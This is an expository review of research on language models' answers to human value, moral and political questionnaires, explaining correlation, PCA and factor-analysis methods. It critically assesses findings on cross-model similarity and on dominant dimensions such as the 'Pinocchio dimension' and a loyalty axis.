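# Dominant factors and similarity across models in language models' answers to value questionnaires

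## What the questionnaires ask and how shared structure is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how text continues by training on very large amounts of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers give the models questionnaires about personal values, moral judgement and politics that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, and score the answers as they would a person's.

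Two patterns recur in the results. Models from different developers give similar answers, and much of the remaining difference between models falls along one or a few dimensions, so a model's position on one questionnaire helps predict its position on the next. These are separate claims that need different evidence, and either can be true without the other. The cause of the patterns is unclear. The models may have learned from much the same text, their developers may have later trained them towards the same manners, or the questionnaires may lead any polite respondent to the same answers.

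### The instruments

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz created the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, usually from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. Schwartz gave the scale more points on the "like me" side because people in pretests used that side more often.

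The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on moral foundations theory, which proposes that moral intuitions fall into a few categories, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Graham, Nosek and colleagues introduced the questionnaire in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). The common version has 30 items, six for each foundation, in two parts that both use a scale from 0 to 5. In one part, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" are to a moral decision. In the other, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", a loyalty item. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* gives both examples.

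The Moral Foundations Vignettes use incidents instead of principles. In each vignette, somebody violates one foundation, and the respondent rates how wrong the behaviour is. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of these scenarios to 21 models from six developers. His set adds a sixth foundation, liberty, and some harmless breaches of convention for comparison, such as a person who won't give up an old rotary phone.

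Political instruments instead return a position. The Political Compass is a website with 62 propositions, such as that the rich are too highly taxed. It offers four levels of agreement, with no middle option, and places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. A voting advice application compares a voter's answers on current policy with those that parties or candidates have given to the same questions. Examples are Smartvote in Switzerland and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany, whose 2021 federal edition included a question about a general speed limit on motorways. A model that takes such a test gets a list of parties ranked by agreement with its answers.

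The World Values Survey is an opinion survey that research teams repeat in many countries. Among other things, respondents rate how justifiable acts such as divorce are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers in this field mainly use the survey to compare models' answers with those of people in different countries. The survey also overlaps with the PVQ, because its sixth wave includes questions that cover Schwartz's ten values. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* draws on these questions.

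### How a model takes a questionnaire

What a model computes is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers set by training. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model only learns to predict the next token in internet-scale text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Post-training then uses a smaller set of human-written examples, or people's feedback on the model's output, to make the base model follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

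A base model given a PVQ portrait and a scale may produce a rating or write another portrait, since both are plausible continuations of the text. An assistant will usually answer or decline. Most studies test post-trained models because the public uses those, as Ye and colleagues point out. Base models matter because if a lean already shows in one, the developer's later training cannot have caused it.

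There is more than one way to get a number out of a model, and the choices are not innocent. Kirgis sends each vignette as a separate request, so no answer can influence the next. The prompt asks the model to rate how wrong the behaviour is, lists the five options from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong") and tells it to reply with the code alone, though it may add a comment on the following line. For most models he asks ten times and averages. Where the developer exposes the model's probabilities, he takes the three likeliest answers and weights each score by its probability:

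$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k\,p_k$$

A model that puts 0.6 on "3" and 0.4 on "4" scores 3.4, which keeps the hesitation that a single reply would hide. (As printed, the formula does not divide by the sum of the three probabilities, so it comes out a little low whenever they add up to less than one.)

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, also send one item per request, together with the questionnaire's own instructions and scale, and ask for one integer. They leave the model's randomness at its default setting and treat unusable replies as missing. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, instead show the model all 57 portraits in the PVQ at once and have it rate them in a single session, to test whether answers within one conversation fit together as one person's would. But a model that can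 see its earlier ratings can make later ones agree with them, so coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a stable disposition than coherence across separate requests.

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that gave human inventories to language models. It tested relatives of BERT, an older design better suited to classifying text than to conversation. For each item, the model assigned a probability to every answer option according to how well that option followed from the item, and the researchers turned these probabilities into scores by the inventory's ordinary rules. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because the outputs of such models vary from run to run, and outsiders cannot tell which version they are testing or what filtering is applied.

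The six English-language models in that study had very similar personality profiles. Their value profiles were less alike. Most models gave low ratings to most values, but one rated achievement highly and another stood out for hedonism and stimulation. On the MFQ, the models tended to put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity than politically moderate Americans do. Kirgis later found roughly the reverse in chat models. This contrast alone is weak evidence that post-training caused the reversal, because the two groups of models also differ in size, design and training text, and the two studies used different questionnaires and scoring.

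These measurements don't require a model to hold values as a person does. Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner state. "Benevolence score" below likewise refers only to such a pattern.

### The structure found in people

A questionnaire for people comes with expectations about which answers go together. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives these expectations for the PVQ from the consequences of acting on a value. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Success also tends to bring authority and social position, so achievement is compatible with power. Seeking novelty undermines custom, so stimulation conflicts with tradition.

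Carried through all ten values, these relations make a circle. Neighbours on it express similar motives, and values on opposite sides express conflicting ones. Two axes summarize it:

- **Self-transcendence against self-enhancement.** Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) oppose power and achievement.
- **Openness to change against conservation.** Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement.

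Schwartz reports evidence for the circular arrangement in samples from 67 nations. To look for it, researchers correlate each pair of values across respondents, then use multidimensional scaling to place strongly correlated values close together on a plane. The circle recurs across samples, but individual samples don't always show it clearly. Schwartz found that the 40-item PVQ separated all ten values in only 44% of the samples he examined, and the 57-item version in 80%. Rozen and colleagues take their human reference from a data set of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

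A second regularity in people matters at least as much for comparisons between models. Rozen and colleagues note that people across societies rate care for those close to them high and dominance over others low, so two strangers will tend to have similar profiles. If two language models both put benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, they have done what most people do. Their agreement is interesting as evidence of homogeneity only if models are closer to one another than people are.

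The moral foundations have a simpler structure of two groups. Care and fairness are called individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding foundations because they hold groups together. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, found in four studies that American-style liberals favour care and fairness over the other three, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. A model that rates cruelty as very wrong and disloyalty as hardly wrong will therefore look liberal on the MFQ, even if it is never asked about politics.

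The questionnaire is meant to measure five foundations, but Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that none of the existing models of its structure fitted adequately. Across five studies with 11,496 participants, they arrived at seven foundations, keeping care and fairness intact and dividing the binding items more finely. They still found the broad individualizing and binding factors, along with a general factor running through the questionnaire. They connect this general factor with acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Since the general factor in human data may come from how people use the scale, a factor that affects every item in a table of models' answers is not necessarily about morality.

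### From a table of answers to a correlation

The results of every questionnaire form a table with one row per model and one column per item, or one column per value if the researcher averages the items that measure it. Each row is a model's profile, and $x_{mi}$ is the score of model $m$ in column $i$.

To ask whether two models agree, one compares two rows. The usual measure is the correlation between the profiles of models $a$ and $b$:

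$$r_{ab}=\frac{\sum_i (x_{ai}-\bar{x}_a)(x_{bi}-\bar{x}_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ai}-\bar{x}_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{bi}-\bar{x}_b)^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is model $a$'s own average over all the columns. The result is 1 when the profiles rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one is the mirror image of the other. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula after replacing scores with ranks, so that only the order of the values counts.

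The correlation $r$ between two models' answers does not change if one model's answers all rise by a point, or if they all move proportionally further from their average. A high correlation therefore means that the two models have similar priorities, but they may still give different numbers on every item. A measure of distance, such as the average gap in points, reflects those differences.

Many value researchers also centre the scores before analysing them. Rozen and colleagues follow the recommended practice of subtracting each respondent's average over all items from each of their value scores. The centred scores show relative priority, so a respondent who tends to choose high numbers no longer appears to hold every value strongly. However, high centred scores on some values must be offset by low scores on others. Ten scores that sum to zero and vary equally will correlate at −1/9 on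 average, so some of the opposition between values in centred data comes from the centring itself. Centring can also remove a general factor of agreement entirely, so analyses of the same answers can find different numbers of dimensions depending on whether the scores were centred.

### Components and factors

Comparing rows shows how closely models agree, but columns are needed to see whether differences between models on one value are related to their differences on others. For example, a model that scores higher than other models on benevolence might also score higher on universalism and lower on power.

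Principal component analysis (PCA) begins by subtracting from each column its average over all the models, $\mu_i$, which leaves the deviations

$$d_{mi}=x_{mi}-\mu_i$$

This is a different subtraction from the one in the correlation formula. There, each model loses its own average over items. Here, each item loses its average over models, and with it goes everything the models have in common. PCA then looks for a set of weights $w_i$, with squares that sum to one, such that the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i d_{mi}$ varies as much as possible from model to model. That is the first component. The second does the same at right angles to the first, and so on. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the models' scores on component $k$, the share of variance it explains is

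$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Plisiecki and colleagues report a first component that accounts for 47.1% of the variance in a table of 50 models by 45 questionnaire scores.

Factor analysis starts from a guess about how the answers arose. With a single factor the model is

$$x_{mi}=\mu_i+\ell_i f_m+e_{mi}$$

where $f_m$ is model $m$'s position on something nobody observes directly, $\ell_i$ (the loading) is how strongly item $i$ depends on it, and $e_{mi}$ is whatever is peculiar to that item. For standardized items this implies that items $i$ and $j$ correlate at $\ell_i\ell_j$. Suppose three items all correlate with one another at 0.64. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 accounts for that, and it explains 64% of the variance, with the other 36% belonging to the separate items. PCA on the same three items gives a first component with 76%, because a component also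 absorbs part of what is peculiar to each item. Percentages from the two methods are not interchangeable.

Several choices in the analysis raise or lower the share for reasons unrelated to psychology. One is standardization, which rescales each column to equal variance. This stops a long questionnaire or a wide scale from dominating the others, but it also gives an item on which the models differ by a tenth of a point as much weight as one on which they differ by three points.

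Having few models also inflates the first component's share of the variance. Once each question's average is subtracted, $n$ models can differ in at most $n-1$ independent directions, so with three models the first component takes at least half of the variance even if the answers are noise. Researchers usually guard against this with parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components that explain more variance than their counterparts in the random tables. This method assumes that the models are independent of each other, as strangers in a survey are, but several versions of one developer's model are not.

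### Agreement and a dominant factor in one small example

Take three imaginary models and four of Schwartz's values.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Power | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of the models | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A minus the average | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B minus the average | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
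| C minus the average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model's own average is 3.75. A's deviations from it are (2.25, 2.25, −2.75, −1.75) and B's are (1.25, 1.25, −1.75, −0.75). Multiplied pair by pair these sum to 11.75, their squares sum to 20.75 and 6.75, and so

$$r_{AB}=\frac{11.75}{\sqrt{20.75\times 6.75}}\approx 0.993$$

The same steps give 0.999 for A and C and 0.997 for B and C. By this measure the three models are practically one.

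PCA starts from the last three rows of the table. A's deviations are the reverse of B's, and C has none. The first component has weights of (½, ½, −½, −½), so A scores 1, B scores −1 and C scores 0. The variance of these scores is 1. Each of the four columns has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 1, so the first component explains 100% of the variance.

That component leaves out the strong shared preference for benevolence and universalism over power, because PCA subtracted the average row at the start. It shows that A and B are at opposite ends of a scale, but not that both rate benevolence far above power. The correlations alone wouldn't reveal that the small differences follow a perfect pattern.

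The 100% also doesn't measure how large the differences are. If A and B moved toward C until they were only a twentieth of a point from it on every value, the first component would still explain all the variance.

In Schwartz's circle, power belongs to self-enhancement and tradition to conservation, but here they move together, so the component matches neither of the human axes. A simpler description, which fits the component completely, is that A and B rank the values in the same order but A gives more extreme ratings. A habit of using the ends of the scale would produce this component even if A and B had the same values.

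With different numbers, homogeneity and a dominant factor can each occur without the other. For example, eight models could each differ from the average profile by half a point on a single value, with one model above the average and one below it for each of the four values. All the profiles would still correlate above 0.97, but the differences would be spread evenly over four directions, so each component would explain 25% of the variance. If instead one group of models answered (6, 6, 1, 2) and another answered (1, 1, 6, 5), one component would again explain all the variance, but the correlation between the groups would be −1.

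Researchers therefore need to compare models' profiles with people's to find evidence of homogeneity, and to examine how a reasonably large set of models varies to find evidence of a dominant factor. A single plot can provide some evidence of both if it includes a human reference. Kirgis plots the average human answers in the same plane as his models, which shows both how far the models are from people and how far they are from one another.

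## Factor analyses of how models differ

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models from 16 developers and searched for a dominant factor across all the questionnaires together. The models included seven from OpenAI and six each from Anthropic and Google. The researchers classify only 11 of the questionnaires as concerning values and attitudes. These include the MFQ, a 30-item Schwartz survey, and scales for right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance. The others cover personality, anxiety, coping, inner speech, well-being and similar subjects, so a component that dominates the whole set may not dominate answers about values.

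Each model answered under three prompts. The neutral prompt doesn't specify who is answering. The human-simulation prompt tells the model to answer as a typical person and not as an AI. The "LLM-analog" prompt tells it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing corresponds to the experience the item describes, and to give a best estimate even when uncertain. The researchers wrote the analog prompt in case the neutral one produced too many refusals, but 93% of the neutral requests returned a usable number. Their main analysis uses the neutral answers.

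It reduces each questionnaire to one score per model before comparing questionnaires:

1. For each questionnaire, keep the models that answered every item, and drop any item on which they all gave the same answer.
2. Run a factor analysis on what remains, or a PCA if there are at least as many items as models, and keep the weights of the first factor or component.
3. Give every model a score, the weighted sum of its standardized answers:

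$$S_{mq}=\sum_{i}\lambda_{qi}\,z_{mi}$$

4. Standardize the 45 scores across models and run PCA on the resulting table of 50 rows and 45 columns.

Here $\lambda_{qi}$ is the weight of item $i$ in questionnaire $q$, and $z_{mi}$ is model $m$'s standardized answer to that item, or zero if the answer is missing.

The first component of the final table explains 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Independent random numbers in a table of this size would give a first component that explains about 8%. The final table's first component has an absolute correlation above 0.5 with 32 of the 45 scores, and its strongest correlations are with the scores for empathy (0.946), mindfulness (0.938) and difficulty in regulating emotions (0.930). Under the analog prompt, the first component still explains 41.3% of the variance.

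### What the 47.1% is a percentage of

The 45 standardized summary scores have a total variance of 45, and the first component accounts for 47.1% of it, or about 21.2. This percentage is also the average squared correlation between the component and the 45 scores, so it measures how much the scores have in common.

Most of the differences in item answers never reach this table, because step 2 keeps a single factor per questionnaire. The loss is largest for instruments about values, as figures from Plisiecki and colleagues show:

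| Questionnaire | Models with complete answers | Factors retained | First factor's percentage of item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Work Ethic | 40 | 4 | 12.0 |
| Individualism–Collectivism | 38 | 3 | 14.8 |
| Right-Wing Authoritarianism | 31 | 3 | 19.7 |
| Schwartz values | 35 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Moral Foundations (MFQ) | 34 | 2 | 23.5 |
| Social Dominance Orientation | 39 | 1 | 33.8 |
| Depression Anxiety Stress Scales | 40 | 1 | 55.7 |
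| Beck Anxiety Inventory | 41 | 1 | 59.9 |

All eight rows come from factor analysis, so the percentages are roughly comparable, although the factors in one questionnaire may overlap. On the two clinical scales, one factor accounts for more than half of the differences between models. On the Schwartz survey, one factor accounts for a fifth, and parallel analysis retains two more.

A rough calculation for the Schwartz survey suggests that the global component explains much less than 47.1% of the variance in answers to value items. The median correlation between a questionnaire's summary and the global component is 0.728, which squares to 0.53. If the Schwartz summary is typical, and the survey's items depend on the component only through that summary, the component explains about 0.53 × 20.2%, or 11%, of the variance in the survey's answers.

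The procedure also favours differences between models that appear across questionnaires. If models differ in a general habit, such as how readily they agree, that habit will tend to be the first factor in many questionnaires, and the final PCA will find it again. Step 2 drops a difference over tradition that forms the second factor of the Schwartz survey. The researchers accept this loss to keep the exploratory analysis simple.

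Some columns also contain little usable data. Only two of the 50 models answered every item of the COPE inventory, a coping questionnaire. The other 48 gave no usable answers, so their scores in that column are all zeros. One poor column can't produce a component this large, but the result for COPE itself is meaningless.

### What separates the two ends

The researchers named the component the "Pinocchio dimension". To interpret it, they calculated how closely the answers to each item follow the models' positions on it:

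$$r_i=\operatorname{cor}_m(x_{mi},\Pi_m)$$

where $x_{mi}$ is model $m$'s answer to item $i$ and $\Pi_m$ is its score on the component. A high $r_i$ means that models with high scores choose higher numbers on that item. For "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", it is 0.817.

Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated 300 items on six properties, including how much the item concerns inner life and how good agreeing with it makes a person look (social desirability). Plisiecki and colleagues could match 289 of these items to an $r_i$. In a regression on all six properties, the standardized coefficient was 0.233 for inner-life content (95% interval 0.054 to 0.413) and −0.406 for social desirability (−0.653 to −0.159). The intervals for the other four properties included zero.

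Models at the high end therefore agree more readily with statements about feelings, sensations and inner speech, and with statements that make the speaker look bad. Models at the low end tend to deny having such experiences and choose the answer that looks better. The component is named after the claims of experience, but social desirability has the larger coefficient.

Together the six ratings explain 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items correlate with the component (after a standard transformation of the correlations). This figure describes differences between items, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference between models comes from inner experience and desirability. Most of the variance remains unexplained, and some of that may be noise.

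If models differ because some of them won't claim experiences, the differences should shrink under the human-simulation prompt, which asks them to answer as a typical person would. The typical variance between models was indeed about 61% lower than under the neutral prompt. The researchers then averaged each model's answers under the neutral prompt, giving the most weight to the items where disagreement had fallen most. This score correlated with the component at 0.864.

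That correlation supports the experience reading less than it appears to, because acquiescence would produce the same result. All the weights are positive, and the score does not reverse items with opposite meanings. For example, "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Feels little sympathy for others" are both among the twenty items where disagreement fell most in relative terms, and a model raises its score by choosing a high number on either.

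The ten items with the most negative correlations fit this suspicion. Seven come from the BIS/BAS scales, including items about being hurt by criticism and acting on the spur of the moment. On these scales, 1 usually means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", so a low number means agreement. Plisiecki and colleagues describe the scale only as 1 to 4. If they kept the usual labels, models at the high end of the component also agree with these items, as models that readily claim feelings should, and the component looks even more like a general readiness to agree.

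Models from the same developer can score far apart on the component. GPT-5.4-Pro has the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scores 1.42. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores −7.54 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 5.52. The scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so these gaps are about 2.6 and 2.8 standard deviations. Command-R7B, a small model from Cohere, has the highest score, 8.05. The researchers suspect that post-training produced the component, but the gaps between models from the same developer make them doubt that anyone aims for a particular score on it.

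### Loyalty in moral judgements

In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a model judges what someone else did, so a reluctance to claim feelings can explain much less of the difference between models. Kirgis tested six models from OpenAI, four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. He ran PCA on the ratings of individual vignettes, then averaged the weights for each foundation to interpret the axes.

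The first axis mainly reflects loyalty. OpenAI's models give particularly mild ratings to disloyal behaviour, and all of them except the early GPT-3.5 Turbo form a group at one end. The second axis separates models that put more weight on sanctity from those that put more on fairness and liberty. Models from the same developer lie close together in the plane. This is consistent with the wide gaps between them on the Pinocchio dimension, because two models can rate disloyalty alike and still describe themselves differently.

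Kirgis plots the human average from a nationally representative American sample in the same plane. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lie nearer to this point, as do other developers' smaller and earlier models. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models lie further away. They rate violations of loyalty and authority less severely, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely.

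The cause of this movement is hard to identify from 21 models, because size, release date and training methods change together across a developer's models. The human reference is an average over many people, and an individual American would usually differ somewhat from it too, so a model's distance from the average does not show that its judgements fall outside the human range.

Correlations between the moral foundations across models only partly match the human pattern. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlate positively with one another, as the theory of binding foundations predicts. Care and fairness, the individualizing pair, do not correlate strongly. Care instead correlates with sanctity and authority, which Kirgis attributes to developers' efforts to prevent toxic output of any kind. A simpler explanation may be that some models judge several kinds of offence more severely than other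 models do.

Kirgis doesn't report the percentage of variance each component explains, so it is unclear whether the loyalty axis is a dominant factor. The size of the table is also unclear, because the main text describes 21 models and 116 vignettes, but the appendix describes the PCA data as 16 sets of responses to 100 questions.

### When the human structure appears

According to a summary by Plisiecki and colleagues, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that factor analysis of models' answers does not recover the human factors, as it should if questionnaires measured the same things in models as in people. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, cite an earlier version of the same work for models' tendency to agree with items, and point out that this tendency undermines measurement invariance,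 the condition that items depend on the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. Without it, a person and a model can get the same score for different reasons.

Rozen and colleagues found that the Schwartz circle appears under one kind of prompt. They ran six models 300 times with each of five prompts, at two settings of randomness. For each set of runs, they correlated 19 values (a finer division of Schwartz's ten), placed the values on a plane by multidimensional scaling and rotated the plane to match the human one. They then added up the squared distances between each value's positions in the two planes, so a perfect match would score zero.

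With the questionnaire's plain instructions, the sums ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. The "value anchor" prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws", lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.23. For Gemini Pro with randomness set to zero, the sum fell from 0.87 to 0.11. Prompts with only a name or a demographic description gave less consistent results.

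The anchor has this effect by giving the anchored value the highest score, raising its neighbours on the circle and lowering the values opposite, so that the scores roughly follow a sine wave around the circle. Under the plain instructions, the 300 runs either hardly differed or gave inconsistent ratings to items for the same value. The circle can appear only if value priorities vary, and here the prompts produced that variation.

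These results are good evidence that models can reproduce how values correlate in people. But every correlation is across personas played by a single model, so GPT-4 and Gemini Pro can both produce Schwartz's circle and still differ from each other on an entirely different dimension.

### Value systems built from models' own words

Questionnaires designed for humans may also miss differences found only among models. Two projects therefore started from words, using the psycho-lexical assumption that a group's vocabulary reflects the values that matter to it.

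Biedma and colleagues developed ValueLex, a method in which models continue prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". They ran more than 30 models, each with several settings for randomness in word choice, which gave 525 "respondents" and 43,884 words. They reduced the words to 197 distinct value terms, ran a factor analysis on which terms occurred together, refined the groups by similarity of meaning and had GPT-4 name them. The three resulting dimensions were Competence (accuracy, efficiency, helpfulness), Character (empathy, kindness, patience) and Integrity (fairness, transparency, accountability). The same procedure applied to base models alone gave four dimensions that resemble the ends of Schwartz's two axes.

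Words that appear together in a model's list do not necessarily represent values that vary together across models. A model may write "accuracy" and "fairness" side by side because such lists are common in corporate mission statements. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tested the method by matching the ValueLex terms to Schwartz's values and repeating the calculation. The resulting pattern mostly contradicted the Schwartz circle. This casts doubt on co-occurrence as a measure of correlation, although the criticism comes from researchers proposing a rival method, and models need not follow the human circle.

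In the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, Ye and colleagues used language models to extract values from existing text by other models, rather than asking models to name their values. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values. For each value, they wrote one request for advice, typically a dilemma such as whether to make a large personal sacrifice to help others. The respondents answered all 123 requests, another language model scored the answers for every value, and PCA gave five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality.

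The 693 respondents in this study were 33 models, each under 21 prompts. One prompt simply told the model to be a helpful assistant. The other twenty, adapted from the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues, told it to answer as an assistant that desires a particular thing, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules. So the opposition between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following may have come largely from the prompts. The five factors describe how models' advice changes when they are assigned different values, and only partly how the models differ without an assigned value.

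The five factors also fit the data only modestly. On held-out data, their comparative fit index was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's ten values scored 0.23 and his four broader groups 0.56. The five factors did slightly worse than either Schwartz version on the root mean square error of approximation, another common measure, where lower is better (0.12 against 0.11 and 0.10). The five factors fit better on most measures, but none of the three systems fits well.

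### Related models as respondents

Factor analysis treats each row of the table as independent evidence about which answers are correlated. Models from one family often share a base model, training text or post-training, so their rows partly repeat one another.

Suppose two developers each supply ten models, and the developers happen to differ in three unrelated habits: how severely their models judge disloyalty, how often they choose the middle of the scale and how they rate religious statements. On each habit, one developer's average is a point above the overall average and the other's a point below. Inside each developer, the three habits vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Across all twenty models, any two habits then correlate in absolute size at

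$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.5^2}=0.8$$

A factor analysis of models from two developers finds one factor that explains 80% of the variance, with loadings of about 0.89. Among models from the same developer, however, knowing one of a model's habits doesn't help predict the others. The factor therefore reflects only which developer made the model, and it would probably change if the sample included a third developer.

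The average profiles of the six developers in Kirgis's study can differ along at most five independent directions, however many models each developer contributes, because the limit that applies to single models also applies to developers. Since his models cluster by developer, his loyalty axis may largely describe how OpenAI's models differ from the rest.

Relatedness also makes chance patterns stronger. If $n$ models come in families of $k$, and answers within a family correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between two unrelated items is as unstable as it would be with only

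$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho^2}$$

independent models. Fifty models in families of five with $\rho=0.6$ are worth about 20. With 45 columns, pure noise would then give a first component of roughly 15%, not 8%. Parallel analysis, which assumes independent models, therefore sets the bar too low and may retain too many factors.

The 47.1% that Plisiecki and colleagues report is well above either level, and the gaps between models within OpenAI and within Google show that their component reflects more than which developer made a model. However, their checks don't account for models being related to one another. They calculate the error intervals for the models' scores by resampling questionnaires while keeping the same 50 models. They also split the models at random into two halves of 25 and found similar patterns of disagreement in both, but a random split usually puts members of one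 family in both halves. The analyses of single questionnaires are more vulnerable to this problem because they use less data. The one for the MFQ uses 34 models and 32 items.

Rows that come from the same model under different settings or prompts are even less independent. Ye and colleagues object that changing the randomness settings, as ValueLex does, hardly changes a model's values. Their own prompts change the answers, but the 693 rows still come from only 33 models, seven of which are different sizes of Qwen1.5. They built their factors on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Unless they kept all 21 rows from each model in the same half, some models appeared in both halves.

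Researchers could subtract each developer's average profile before the analysis and check directly whether the component remains. They could also use only one model per family, or repeat the analysis leaving out each developer's models in turn.

### Is there a single prosocial axis?

The review by Ye and colleagues lists findings that models favour universalism and benevolence over power and achievement, behave prosocially in tests of how they divide resources, and often prioritize minimizing harm. These results describe averages, so they don't show that models differ mainly in how prosocial or averse to harm they are. PCA leaves out what models have in common, so if all of them were equally kind, kindness could not be an axis of difference. The same review also lists findings that models differ in their value orientations and moral preferences, but it doesn't reduce those differences to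 one dimension.

The Pinocchio dimension partly overlaps with a prosocial axis, because helping others is socially desirable and models low on the dimension prefer socially desirable answers. But it is most strongly linked to how models describe their emotions and attention. Plisiecki and colleagues needed two factors for the MFQ and three for the Schwartz survey, the questionnaires most relevant to the claim.

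The vignette results fit poorly with the claim that aversion to harm is the main difference between models. If it were, care should drive the first axis, but Kirgis found that loyalty does. The link between care, authority and sanctity could reflect a general caution about offensive behaviour, but fairness does not follow the same pattern.

The strongest evidence for a single axis, which appears to run from caution to boldness, comes from the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach. Among its five factors, Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with Risk-Taking. Ye and colleagues also used the five factors to predict which of two models would score higher on a safety benchmark, and were right 87% of the time. The three positively correlated factors raised the predicted safety, while Risk-Taking and Self-Competence lowered it.

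This axis is less clearly one of concern for others. In the same data, Risk-Taking correlates at −0.779 with Schwartz's security and −0.715 with conformity, but at only 0.087 with benevolence. Social Responsibility correlates at 0.645 with benevolence. Caution and concern for others thus vary separately, much as Schwartz's two axes do in people. However, the prompts were derived from Schwartz's values, which may have contributed to that separation.

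*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed models' internal representations and found that moral content separates into several dimensions rather than falling along a single continuum of harm. This shows that models have more than one moral distinction available when they answer. It does not establish how models differ from one another, since fifty models could all represent loyalty and harm separately and still disagree only about loyalty.

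## How similar value and moral profiles are across developers

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the same test to ten models and 47 people who were born and live in the United States, which is needed to tell whether models agree with one another more than people do. Five of the models come from American companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5).

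All the models took the PVQ-40 and a second test based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, with 600 posts each on careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For every post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions, each with four options representing different values, for a total of 15,000 questions. In one question, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house without having consulted the other parent. The other parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the two had agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

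A respondent's scenario profile is the share of choices that went to each value, minus the 10% that random choice would give.

On the PVQ, the models rank self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and power, achievement and tradition lowest. Any two models correlate above 0.85, unless one is Gemini, whose average correlation with the others is 0.70. On the scenarios, every pair of models correlates between 0.99 and 1.00, Gemini included, regardless of the developer's country. Correlations between pairs of people range from −0.79 to 0.98. The language of the test also seems to matter little. When Huang and colleagues gave the models a Chinese PVQ, each model's answers correlated with its English ones at 0.95 or higher.

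A correlation of 0.99 here means that two models have nearly the same overall mix of values, but they can still give different advice on the same post. If two models each choose the benevolent action 15% of the time, they match on benevolence even if they choose it for entirely different posts.

### How much of the contrast with people is sampling error

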